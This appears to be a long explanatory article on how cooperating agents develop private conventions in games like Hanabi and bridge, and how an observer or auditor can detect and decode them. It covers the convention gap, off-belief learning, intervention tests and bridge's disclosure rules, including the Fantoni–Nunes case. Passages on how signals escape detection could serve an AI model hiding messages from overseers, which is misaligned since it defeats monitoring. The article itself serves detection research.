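|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People with people** | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 points |
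| **People with AI partners** | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 points |
| **Rule-based agents together** | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 points |

The result for rule-based agents mostly reflects their caution. In 81.7% of their plays, the card was certain to succeed on a literal reading, and such plays have a gap of zero whatever the partner meant. On the remaining plays, the gap was −3.5 points for these agents and +45.2 for human pairs.

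People in human pairs clearly had a better basis for choosing cards than how safe each card looked to the literal observer. On average, the observer rated the cards they played as riskier than the safest-looking cards in their hands on the same turns. But those safest-looking cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards they played.

The size of the gap also depends on the partner. Two of the AI partners, Full and Intentional, choose hints by predicting how the person will respond. The third, Outer, gives people information they lack without considering how they will use it. The cards people played had similar predicted failure rates with all three partners, from 38% to 41%. But the actual failure rates were 14.4% with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer, so the gaps were 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 points. Among participants who played with both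 Full and Outer, the gap averaged 16 points higher with Full, so differences between the people can't explain the result.

These averages don't describe people in general. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays by humans with AI partners, but weighting every participant equally lowers the gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points. The human pairs came largely from a community that publishes and teaches its own conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap.

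### Off-belief learning

Agents trained to use conventions to different degrees provide another test of the measure. Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, produces an ordered series of such agents.

OBL avoids the mutual adaptation that produces private codes in self-play by separating the past from the future. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects future moves to come from the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action a is

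Q(a | h) = Σ P(x | h, π₀) · V(x, a, π₁)

where h is what the player has seen and x is a possible full state of the game, including the hidden cards. V is the expected score if the player takes action a in state x and everyone follows π₁ from then on.

In Hanabi, a second network first learns to guess the player's hand from games played by π₀. During training, the program replaces the player's real hand with one drawn from those guesses, simulates the player's move and the partner's reply with that hand, and uses the result to update the agent. The agent therefore can't learn from a link between the partner's hints and the player's real cards unless π₀ would have produced the same link.

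For the first level, π₀ plays at random. A random player is no more likely to hint "green" when the green card is playable than when it isn't, so the agent learns only that the card is green. It still expects its partner to play sensibly in future. In the cat-and-dog game, level-1 agents spent points to remove the wall and scored 5 overall. They attached no meaning to the light, but they could count on a partner who saw the animal to guess correctly. Agents trained only to respond to a random partner expected a random guess even with the wall gone, so they left the game for a guaranteed 1 point.

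The second level uses the first level as π₀. Because a level-1 agent prefers to hint useful cards, a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful, and later levels build on this. Hu and colleagues proved that once π₀ and the amount of randomness in the agent's choices are fixed, each level has only one solution. In two-player Hanabi, level-1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76.

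In theory, the ladder would never produce a code in the scout game, because the tiles have no literal meaning to build on. The rational speech act model fails there for the same reason. Actual training can deviate from the theory, however. In the cat-and-dog game, small errors grew until higher-level agents from different runs no longer agreed.

*The Convention Gap* measured agents from this ladder over 1,000 self-play games per level:

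| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 points |
| **2** | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 points |
| **3** | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 points |
| **4** | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 points |
| **5** | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 points |

Agents at each higher level chose cards that looked riskier, yet they all failed less often than the level 1 agent. One would expect this if the gap between apparent risk and actual failures reflects how much the agents read into each other's hints, although no theorem guarantees it. The table uses one trained agent per level, but Fukushima and Puphal found the same ordering of levels 2 to 5 in all five sets of agents they tested.

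The small gap at level 1 is consistent with these agents having learned literal play. Their partners in these games were other level-1 agents, which prefer to hint useful cards, so the hints carried extra information even though the receiver had learned to ignore it. When a level-1 agent played its newest card and no hint had pointed to that card, its failure rate was 13.9 points higher than predicted, probably because its partner would often have hinted the card if it had been playable.

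### Where the gap lies

Because the gap is an average over plays, an observer can split it by situation to look for the signals. Fukushima and Puphal did this for human pairs and for agents at every level:

| Situation | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | Human pairs: share of plays | Human pairs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight after a colour hint on the card** | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
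| **Straight after a rank hint on the card** | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
| **Card hinted earlier** | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| **Newest card, never hinted** | 0.8% | +23.5 | 2.9% | +48.8 |
| **Older card, never hinted** | 0.7% | +18.3 | 2.5% | +43.2 |

Plays made immediately after a colour hint account for 75% of the level-5 gap. The literal observer expects 41.1% of them to fail, because a colour hint does not reveal a card's rank, but only 0.8% do. At level 1, such plays make up 18.1% of the total and have a gap of only 1.0 point. Much of what the agents learn between level 1 and level 5 is therefore a single rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

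An observer can also miss signals by grouping different situations too broadly. At level 5, cards hinted earlier seem to contribute little, with a gap of 6.4 points. But this group includes cards that the player held for a turn or more before playing, knowing their colour from a hint but not their rank. Their gap was about 62 points, larger than for any type of play straight after a hint. The group's average was small because it also included many much safer plays. Fukushima and Puphal found these finer categories by computer, using half of the games to define them and the other half to measure the gaps, so that they wouldn't mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

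At level 5, the gap also changes during a game, rising from 6.8 points in the first five turns to 36.7 points around turns 20 to 24, then falling. The actual failure rate stays between about 2% and 3% throughout, so the gap changes because of how risky the chosen cards look. An observer who watched only the opening turns would miss most of the evidence.

### The finesse

The largest difference between people and agents involves hints that point to one card but mean that the partner should play another. In human pairs, players sometimes responded to a colour hint by immediately playing a different card that no hint had ever pointed to. This matches a convention called the finesse, which the website's community teaches along with an agreed position for the card to play. The literal observer predicted a failure rate of 69.6% for these 193 plays, but only 5.7% failed.

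No level of the OBL ladder comes close to that gap of nearly 64 points. Level-5 agents rarely make the play, and when they do, their gap is about 6 points. Yet they score higher overall, averaging 24.16 points a game compared with 18.52 for the human pairs.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the ladder may be unable to express such a hint. Each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it, and the first level treats a hint as information about the cards it touches. They haven't tested this, but it would explain why five levels of reasoning didn't produce a convention that people can teach one another.

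The pattern also appears in a second collection of 1,858 human games from the same website, which shares no games with the first. When players responded to a colour or rank hint by playing a different card that had never been hinted, the gap was 57.9 points in the first collection and 43.0 in the second, compared with 2.5 for level-5 agents. Both collections come from the same community, so they show that its players use the finesse regularly but not that Hanabi players elsewhere do.

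Training a network to copy human moves might capture human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 games from the second collection and paired it with a level-5 agent. The network learned to play its newest card straight after a colour hint on that card, with a gap of 59.9 points, but its gap after colour hints on other cards was −5.7. They take this as evidence that copying preserves common conventions and loses rare ones. The choice of partner weakens that conclusion. The level-5 agent hardly ever uses finesses, so even a perfect copy of a human player would have made mistakes if it had read finesses into that agent's hints.

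### Gaps without codes and codes without gaps

A positive gap can arise without an arbitrary code. The simulations in *The Convention Gap* included partners that tried to hint playable cards. When the other player's rule was to play the newest of the cards just hinted, the gap was 1.2 points with one of these partners and 15.5 with another. The hints conveyed more than their literal content, but a newcomer could easily guess that a helpful partner would point out playable cards. The size of the gap can't distinguish a convention that is easy to guess from a private code.

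A code can also leave no overall gap between the predicted and actual success rates. Suppose the scout always steps on red for site 1 and blue for site 2, but the digger ignores the tile and always digs at site 1. The literal observer predicts that 30% of the digs will fail, and 30% do. Splitting the record by tile exposes the signal, because digs after red always succeed and digs after blue always fail. The gaps are +30 points after red and −70 after blue, and they cancel overall because 70% of the digs follow red.

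The same thing happened in Hanabi when a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner. The level-1 agent's overall gap was 0.1 points, compatible with zero, but the gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to, +2.5 on cards hinted once and +0.3 on cards hinted more often. An overall gap near zero therefore can't show that a partner's choices conveyed nothing.

An observer looking for hidden signals should group plays using only what the player could have known beforehand. Selecting plays by what happened later can create a gap between predicted and actual results that is unrelated to signals. For example, keeping only high-scoring games removes many failed plays, so the remaining ones look better than predicted.

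Even when a gap comes from a code, an observer can't identify the code or the goal from it. In the scout game, the two perfect codes both produce a gap of +42 points. A team that avoids the treasure produces a gap of −42, because the literal observer predicts that 58% of its digs will miss the treasure and all of them do. A team that wants the treasure but has clashing codes also produces a gap of −42.

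The observer doesn't need to know the goal to detect a signal. The proof works for any outcome that depends on the hidden information, whether or not the agents care about it. The observer only has to see that outcome and calculate its literal probability. Both are easy in Hanabi, but in most other settings the observer would have to estimate the literal probability, and errors in the estimate could be mistaken for a gap.

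A larger gap also doesn't mean better teamwork. When the AI partner Full played its own cards, it had a gap of 16.9 points but failed 15.4% of the time. Intentional had no gap and almost never failed, because it almost always waited until a card was certain to succeed. A signal can also contribute a lot to the gap without being essential, since agents can sometimes replace a blocked move with little loss.

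### Was anyone listening?

When the digger ignores the tile, the scout is sending a signal that nobody uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what another agent does. They found that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent is listening.

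Researchers trained pairs of neural-network agents on games in which each agent chose an action and a payoff table set their rewards. Both agents could see the table, which changed every round, and they could exchange messages before acting, with no reward or penalty for sending them. An agent's messages came to predict its own next action. In the smallest game, with two actions and four messages, the mutual information between messages and actions was about 0.20 nats, compared with almost zero for random messages. Someone studying the records would probably have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

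However, when the researchers changed only the message, the other agent's choices hardly ever changed. They then trained new agents, using a program that replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages the new agents chose predicted their senders' actions just as well as before, although they could not have helped anyone.

This happened because a single network produced both the message and the action. Its internal features grouped situations by which action to take, and the message reflected that grouping as a side effect. When the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions, the mutual information in the smallest game fell to 0.03.

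An observer can also miss real listening in the records. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and its partner always chooses the best reply. Because the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement changes too. Averaged over many rounds, the partner's actions will look unrelated to the announcements, even though the partner relies on them every time.

Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend testing for listening by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, then checking whether the receiver's action changes. Removing the messages is a poor substitute, because a network may play badly when given an unfamiliar input, even if the messages had given it no information.

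By this standard, a convention gap in games with a fair shuffle and no outside information is evidence of signalling, but not of listening. The level-1 agents had a small gap even though they had learned not to interpret their partners' choices. The human players succeeded with cards that looked riskier, which suggests that they were listening, but the records alone can't prove it.

Fukushima and Puphal's games between agents of different levels come closer to a test, because they change the partner but keep the same receiver. In self-play, about 1% of a level-5 agent's plays straight after a colour hint failed. With a level-1 partner, whose colour hints don't reliably mark playable cards, 13.3% failed. The level-5 agent seems to have kept treating colour hints as instructions to play when its partner didn't mean them that way. But changing the partner also changes which situations arise,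 so this is a rougher test than changing a single hint and keeping the rest of the game the same.

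## How can an observer learn what the moves mean?

An observer trying to decode a team's signals often has only a record of play. One who can also choose the agents' partners or interfere with their moves can learn more.

### Two unknowns in one record

An observer of the scout game has to learn both which site red stands for and whether the team wants the treasure found. The same tiles and digs can fit opposite goals if the codes are also opposite, as the example of the seeking and avoiding teams showed.

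An observer who learns either the agents' code or their goal can use the moves to infer the other. Most methods for learning a code from recorded play assume that the goal is known.

### Working out messages from what listeners do

*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) compares its observer to an infant listening to adults talk about things the infant can't see. A speaker knows which square of a grid is the goal and sends the listener a message. The listener, which sees only the message and its own position, walks to the goal and loses a point for each step. The observer sees the message and the moves, but not the goal or the listener's starting square.

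Suppose the grid is four squares wide and four high, and a listener responds to a message by moving right, right and up. If the listener wastes no steps, it must have finished in one of the two right-hand columns and above the bottom row, so the goal is in one of 6 of the 16 squares. If another listener responds to the same message by moving left and up, the goal can't be in the rightmost column, so three squares remain. If a third listener moves up three times, the goal must be in the top row, which leaves one square.

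Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to infer a player's start and goal from its recorded moves. The network estimates both, then simulates how a player trained on the known reward would walk between them. Training adjusts the estimates to make the simulated moves match the recorded ones. On a 5-by-5 grid, the network identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly. It was one step off for another 12 and two steps off for the last.

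The test favoured the network because the recorded walks came from the same trained player that it used in its simulations, and because each message had one fixed meaning. In practice, an observer may not know which of several good strategies the agents use. Cope and McBurney note that considering only some of them saves computation but risks excluding the right one.

The network also depends on knowing the reward. An earlier paper, *Joining the Conversation* (Cope and McBurney, 2023), compares modelling a speaker to IRL, except that the listener's target is hidden instead of the reward. A team might instead score when the listener reaches the square *opposite* the one the speaker saw, across the grid's centre. The network could infer where the listener was going, but it would treat that square as the one the speaker had seen. It would misread every message except the one for the centre,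 even though the simulated moves would still match the record.

### Observationally augmented self-play

Knowing the reward also helps an agent that has to join a group without training with it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined self-play with a small sample of the group's behaviour:

1. Record a few of the group's moves, along with the situation in which each was made.
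2. Build a simulation of the task, including its reward, and put a new agent in every role.
3. Train the new agents together, rewarding them for good results and also for choosing the recorded moves in the recorded situations.
4. Take one trained agent out of the simulation and put it in the real group.

In step 3, each agent i tries to maximise

J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where J is its expected reward with its current training partners, the sum covers the recorded moves for its role, and λ controls how much the sample counts.

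The agent learns how to do the task from the reward, so it needs the observed moves only to identify which convention the group follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is playing an equilibrium. A game usually has far fewer equilibria than possible strategies, so a few moves can be enough to pick out the right one. Ordinary imitation would need far more data, because it has to learn from examples what to do in every situation.

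In one experiment, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener that has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, codes that give each landmark its own symbol. Seeing the symbol for one landmark leaves 342 possible codes, a second leaves 18, and the third leaves one. A new speaker could learn the code by imitation alone. Imitation failed badly for a new listener, which also had to learn how to move, but augmented self-play succeeded with a fairly small sample.

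In another experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty recorded moves, two per agent, were enough for augmented self-play to learn which side a given group drove on, but too few to learn to drive by imitation.

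Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a result for a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to their best response and the sample affects only where they start. In games where this process always settles and a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner does, the sample can only increase the number of starting points that lead to the group's convention.

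Forcing agents to follow the sample throughout training could create new equilibria. Suppose five agents choose A or B and score by matching one another. If one must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, which would not be stable if the fifth could switch. In the experiments, though, giving the sample a constant weight didn't seem to cause this problem.

### What changes when the reward is unknown

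Augmented self-play needs the team's reward J, which an auditor trying to find out what the team wants can't supply. Given the wrong reward, it may find an equilibrium of the wrong game that still fits the sample well.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's third experiment, two agents moved around a grid, where each could collect plants for 1 point or earn 5 by stepping on a stag at the same moment as its partner. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. To create a group that did, the researchers trained agents with different payoffs, under which plants were worth nothing and stepping on the stag without a partner earned 0.1. They then trained new agents using the original payoffs and a sample of the hunters' moves. These agents often learned to hunt, and they cooperated well with the hunters.

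The hunters had learned from a reward that made plants worthless, and their new partners from one that made plants valuable. They still worked together successfully. But an auditor who took this success as confirmation of the assumed reward would have been wrong about how the hunters had been trained to value plants.

### Signals without their situations

An observer may have a long record of signals without knowing what prompted them. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) extends augmented self-play to use such records. A second network is trained to distinguish the new agent's signals from the group's, and the agent is trained to fool it. The agent therefore learns to use signals in the same proportions as the group.

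Counting how often each signal appears can rule out many codes. With ten equally common situations and two signals, there are 1,024 ways to assign a signal to each situation. If the group uses the first signal in five of the situations, 252 assignments remain. If it uses that signal in only one, 10 remain. In the scout game with the usual 70/30 odds, an observer who knows the odds could identify a perfect code just by counting tiles, since the colour used in 70% of rounds must stand for site 1. At even odds, both colours would be expected equally often, so counting couldn't identify the code.

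Tucker and colleagues also tested the method on networks that compress images of handwritten digits into points on a plane. The points formed clusters, mostly one per digit. A new network that learned only from unpaired points reproduced the general shape of the clusters but attached the wrong digits to them. Eight examples that paired an image with its point corrected this. An observer could similarly reproduce the overall pattern of a team's signals but be wrong about what every one of them meant.

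In each experiment, for at least one number of paired examples, the new method did as well as the others did with twice as many. It gained little from the unpaired data until it had a few pairs to establish what the moves meant.

### Learning from large communities and other teams

The drivers had only two conventions to choose between, while human communities may have many that overlap. The human Hanabi players discussed earlier share a published system, but *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt, sometimes within one game.

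To build agents that play like these people, Dizdarević and colleagues trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitated behaviour. They released only 1,858 of the games, to encourage research on learning human conventions from less data. The baseline methods they tried had significant difficulty cooperating with the human-like agents.

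Records of *other* teams can also help an observer learn a code, and using them doesn't require assuming a reward. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained networks on Hanabi games played by several different agents. Each network learned to infer a player's hidden cards from what the player had seen, including the partner's moves. The researchers then tested each network on an agent whose games it had not been trained on. Networks trained on 6 or 12 other agents were nearly as accurate as one trained on the new agent.

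The predictions also suggested what the hints conveyed. Hints between ordinary self-play agents seemed to be more about what to do with a card, such as play or discard it, than about exactly which card it was. Hints between Other-Play agents seemed to also convey the card's identity.

An auditor with similar records could learn a team's code first and then use it to investigate the team's goal. The training records would have to include the private information and come from teams similar enough to the new one. Within each of Muglich and colleagues' groups, the agents had been trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting points, so the results don't show that the network could decode the moves of agents trained in another way.

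### Swapping partners

An observer who controls the pairings can test whether agents from different teams understand one another, but this doesn't necessarily reveal what the agents want. In the example of the seeking and avoiding teams, both diggers dig at site 1 on red and at site 2 on blue. Swapping the diggers would change nothing, although the teams have opposite goals.

Swaps are more informative if the observer looks at which plays fail. Fukushima and Puphal found that when a level-1 OBL agent gave the colour hints, plays made right after the hints failed more often when the receiving agent's level was higher, from 4.6% at level 2 to 13.3% at level 5. This suggests that higher-level agents rely more heavily on colour hints.

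Swapping partners can also show that two agents' conventions overlap. When a level-2 agent played with a level-5 agent, their convention gaps were 13.4 and 14.0 percentage points, respectively, compared with 12.4 and 21.7 in self-play. The level-5 agent thus seems to have made mainly the risky-looking plays that its partner's hints supported. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that each level's conventions are roughly a subset of the next level's. The lower-level agent always moved first in these games, so the order of play could explain some of the smaller differences.

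For many systems, the only available partners will be agents from other runs of the same program. Wolski and colleagues tested whether these partners are enough by also pairing agents trained with different versions of the code. The scores did not differ meaningfully, but the test covered only Other-Play agents in one game, Yokai, so the result may not hold for other methods or tasks.

### Separating the task from the partner

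Some moves make sense with any partner, while others depend on an agreement. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, Bob and Alice have to reproduce a pattern on a 2-by-2 grid. Bob places the red block and Alice the blue one, but only Bob can see the pattern. He first puts the red block in the top-right corner, which is wrong, and on his next turn moves it to the correct place at the bottom right. Alice then correctly puts the blue block at the top left.

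The pair had learned that Bob's first move puts the red block horizontally opposite the place where the blue block belongs. An observer who took the moves literally would think Bob had made a mistake and corrected it.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, designed an agent that learns these two kinds of knowledge separately. It has one task module, which it uses with everyone, and a partner module for each partner. Its probability of taking action a in situation s with partner i is

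πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · hᵢ(a | z)

where g comes from the task module, hᵢ comes from the partner module, and z is information about the situation that the task module passes on.

Many combinations of g and hᵢ would produce the same behaviour, so this structure alone doesn't guarantee that the task module learns only about the task. Shih and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for differences between g and its average behaviour across all n partners:

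D(s) = Σ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s) |

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over partners. If the agent takes the same action with every partner, the task module learns that action. If its best action depends on the partner, the task module spreads its probability over the good actions and the partner modules select among them.

Suppose a digger trains with scouts, half of whom use red to mean site 1 and half to mean site 2. The task module learns to give each site a probability of 50% when the digger sees red, and each partner module learns what that scout means by red. But if all the scouts used red for site 1, the task module would learn this as part of the task. An observer that uses the same approach needs partners with different conventions, or it will mistake a convention they all share for a rule of the task.

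In the block game, Shih and colleagues' agent trained with six partners and then adapted to six new ones faster than agents trained by the comparison methods. Their agent also did better than a similar one without the penalty when the task changed but the partners stayed the same. It knew which partner it had and trained on the task's true reward, advantages an auditor may lack. Muglich and colleagues object that the method has been shown only on small problems. The agent played a version of Hanabi with one colour.

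People seem to carry conventions between tasks too. Shih and colleagues asked 23 pairs of people to choose the same option without communicating. Some problems had one good answer and others had two equally good ones. After five tries, each pair moved on to new problems. Pairs did much better on their first try at a new problem when it had the same two good answers as one they had practised than when it had two different ones. If this also holds for a team of agents, an observer who decodes a signal in one task can reasonably guess its meaning in a similar one.

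### Blocking moves

An observer that controls the agents can test how much they depend on a signal by preventing them from using it. Fukushima and Puphal did this with level-5 Hanabi agents. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen type of situation, their program removed that move and the agent took its next-best one. The agents could not retrain, and every test used the same 1,000 decks.

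Blocking any common move can disrupt a game, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a signal mattered. The researchers therefore ran control games in which they blocked plays at random, as often as in the original test. The difference between the two drops in score estimates how much that particular signal contributed. To check the estimate, they also blocked plays in three situations where conventions contributed almost nothing. The difference there was within about 0.1 points of zero, as expected.

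The agents' most important convention is to play a card straight after a colour hint on it. Blocking this response for both players lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. The share of plays involving cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%. The convention gap for those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points, and they failed no more often. The agents could still use what they had learned from the hint, so much of the drop in score may have come from the delay.

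The researchers then prevented the agents from ever playing a card that only colour hints had pointed to. The score fell by 5.77 points, nearly three times as much as before, and the overall convention gap fell to 3.5 points. An observer who ran only the first test would have greatly underestimated the importance of colour hints.

Fukushima and Puphal also used the finer categories they had found by computer. They blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap, first one at a time and then all together:

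| Plays blocked | Change in score | Overall convention gap |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 21.3 points |
| **Largest contributor only** | −0.39 | 18.9 points |
| **Each of the eight separately, losses added** | −0.77 | Not applicable |
| **All eight together** | −1.84 | 14.3 points |

The largest contributor made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of about 57 points. Yet the agents lost 0.27 points when plays were blocked at random at the same rate, so at most 0.12 points of the loss from blocking this category could be due to losing the signal. That 0.12 was not clearly different from zero. When all eight categories were blocked, the agents lost over a point more than the sum of the separate losses. This makes sense if the agents can replace one blocked signal with another but run out of substitutes when several are blocked.

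For example, suppose the scout in the scout game can also step on a green tile, and the pair uses either red or green to mean site 1 and blue to mean site 2. If only red or only green is blocked, the scout can use the other, and the pair finds the treasure just as often. If both are blocked, the scout has to step on blue every round, so the digger always digs at site 2 and finds the treasure in only 30% of rounds.

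So a signal can be frequent and carry a lot of information without being essential. To find out whether a team can manage without a signal, an observer has to block the signal's likely substitutes too.

The performance loss also depends on whether the agents can adapt. With only blue available, a retrained digger would ignore the tile and dig at site 1, finding the treasure 70% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal likewise describe the losses they measured as upper bounds on what would remain after retraining. Apart from a few checks, their blocking tests used a single trained level-5 agent, so the exact losses may differ for other agents.

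When a move is blocked, what the agents do instead can be a clue to their goal. A scout that only liked red would have no reason to choose green for site 1 and blue for site 2 when red was blocked. A scout that switched to green at the right times would seem more likely to be trying to tell the digger something, although it could also have learned the switch as a habit. An observer would still need to see where the treasure was to know whether the team wanted it found.

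### When the code is public

In bridge, an agent can start with a code that people have already written down. Two pairs of players compete, and each player sees only their own cards. Before play begins, the players take turns making calls, most of which are bids. A bid names a number of tricks (rounds) to win and a trump suit, or no trump suit. Partners also use bids to tell each other about their hands, and the rules require them to disclose what their bids mean.

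In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), Lockhart, Burch and colleagues wanted an agent that could bid with human partners. They began with a million deals played by WBridge5, a program that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times. WBridge5 bid these deals using Standard American Yellow Card, a published bidding system popular with casual partnerships online. A network trained to imitate WBridge5 predicted its calls correctly 93.9% of the time.

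The researchers then used search to improve the agent. At each decision, their program generates possible hands for the other players and uses its models of those players to favour hands that would have led to the calls made so far. It tries several calls with these hands, estimates the results, and makes the better calls more likely. An observer of a private code can't infer hands from calls this way until it has learned what the calls mean.

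During this training, the agent's simulated partner always followed the imitated WBridge5 policy. If the agent invented a new meaning for a bid, its partner would misunderstand the bid and the score would fall. The agent could therefore improve its judgement but had little incentive to develop a private code.

Lockhart and colleagues measured the results in international match points (IMPs), the scale used to compare scores in tournaments. They also trained an agent with copies of itself as partners:

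| Agent, with search during play | As a partner for WBridge5 | With a copy of itself, against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the fixed WBridge5 model** | +0.48 IMPs per deal | +0.56 IMPs per deal |
| **Trained with itself** | +0.12 IMPs per deal | +0.85 IMPs per deal |

A positive score in the first column means the agent was a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 was. The agent trained with the fixed model was the better partner for WBridge5, while the agent trained with itself did better when paired with its own copy. The agent trained with itself still remained compatible with WBridge5, which Lockhart and colleagues attribute to its starting policy and the gradual way it learned. It also had more training, so sticking to a shared code isn't the only reason for the difference of 0.29 IMPs in the second column.

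One of the researchers, an expert player, then bid 32 deals with the agent trained on the fixed model and with WBridge5. The agent did better than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so the trial was too small to show that it was the better partner. The expert reviewed the hands and found that the agent had followed the published system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement.

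## How has competitive bridge dealt with private signals?

The published system those agents used is one of many, because players can't describe a bridge hand well with ordinary bids. Each player holds 13 cards, and there are only 35 possible bids, plus a pass and two calls that raise the stakes. Partners therefore agree that some bids mean something other than what they name. After an opening bid of one no-trump, for example, many pairs use a reply of two clubs, which has nothing to do with clubs, to ask whether partner has four cards in hearts or spades. Opponents who took the reply literally would misjudge the hand, and a pair whose bids nobody else understood could win through secrecy rather than skill. The rules of bridge therefore let partners give bids special meanings but don't let them keep those meanings secret from opponents.

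### The duty to disclose

Law 40 of the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge, the international tournament rules, covers "partnership understandings". According to *Partnership Understandings*, the online copy of the law from the Polish bridge union (PZBS), partners can reach an understanding through discussion or through experience of playing together, and must make it available to their opponents in either case. The definition is broad enough to cover the codes that agents develop during self-play without proposing or agreeing to them.

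Tournament authorities decide how pairs disclose their methods. They may require a system card, on which a pair lists its understandings before play. Opponents can consult the card at certain times, such as when it is their turn to bid, but the pair normally can't use its own card as a reminder. The authorities may also require alerts, which warn opponents that a call has a special meaning. An understanding is special if a significant number of players in the tournament may not readily understand and anticipate it. By default, this includes every call with an artificial meaning. The authorities can ban any special understanding.

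Opponents can also ask what a call means. The caller's partner must then disclose any special information from the partnership's agreements or experience, but doesn't have to explain inferences from general bridge knowledge. The opponents therefore learn the part of the meaning they couldn't have worked out themselves.

A player may depart from the announced system, even to deceive, as long as their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. Suppose an opening bid of one spade promises a strong hand, and a player makes it with a weak one. The first time, the bid fools the partner as well as the opponents. If the player keeps doing it, the partner will start to allow for it. Under Law 40, repeated deviations count as an implicit understanding, which the pair must disclose. If the pair's failure to disclose it damages the opponents, the tournament director adjusts the score.

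Law 40 has not changed since 2017. The World Bridge Federation's *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023) announced changes to only Laws 73 and 89, effective January 2024. In *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (2022), the federation had already begun collecting ideas for the next full review.

Some codes are illegal even when disclosed. Law 73 restricts partners to communicating through their calls and plays, which they must make without emphasis or mannerism. A pair may agree that leading a low card shows an honour, but they may not agree that laying the card down sideways shows one, even if they tell everyone.

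### The accusation against Fantoni and Nunes

Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then among the world's highest-ranked players, represented Monaco at the 2014 European Championships. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) describes how others came to accuse them of signalling through the position of a card, which they denied.

The accusation concerned the opening lead, the first card a defender plays. The leader's partner wants to know whether the leader has a high honour (an ace, king or queen) left in that suit, to help decide whether to play the suit again.

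Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of the pair's matches and thought they placed their opening leads unnaturally. Mevius first suspected a signal in the match against Russia, and worked out a possible meaning from three more matches. A vertical card meant the leader had an unseen high honour in the suit, and a horizontal card meant the leader did not. Mevius then checked the idea on three matches, two of which had not been used to develop it.

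In September 2015, Mevius sent the idea to Kit Woolsey, a professional player, without saying which matches had suggested it. Woolsey added that in contracts with a trump suit, a vertical card from any other suit could also be a singleton, the leader's only card in that suit. The combined rule correctly predicted the position of 82 of 85 leads.

The European Bridge League investigated, and in July 2016 its disciplinary committee banned each player for five years and barred them from playing together for life. The players appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where three arbitrators heard the case.

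The League had to prove its charge to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than a balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard becomes stricter as the allegation becomes more serious, and the panel wanted a high level of certainty in this case. It also read the relevant part of Law 73 as requiring both that the players had arranged a method of communication in advance and that they had used it to exchange information.

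### Was there a pattern?

Nicholas Hammond, one of the League's experts, recorded the opening leads from all 13 matches. Hammond classified each card as vertical or horizontal, whichever was closer, and left out one that Fantoni had moved several times. That left 112 leads:

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| **Unseen high honour in the suit** | 42 | 3 |
| **No unseen high honour** | 5 | 62 |

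If the position of a card had nothing to do with the leader's hand, about 19 of the 47 vertical leads should have come from suits with an unseen high honour. There were 42. Hammond compared this to drawing 47 balls from an urn of 45 blue and 67 red ones and getting 42 blue. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability is

C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) / C(112, 47) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹

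or about 1 in 675 billion billion. A general habit of placing cards vertically can't explain the result, because the calculation takes the number of vertical leads as given.

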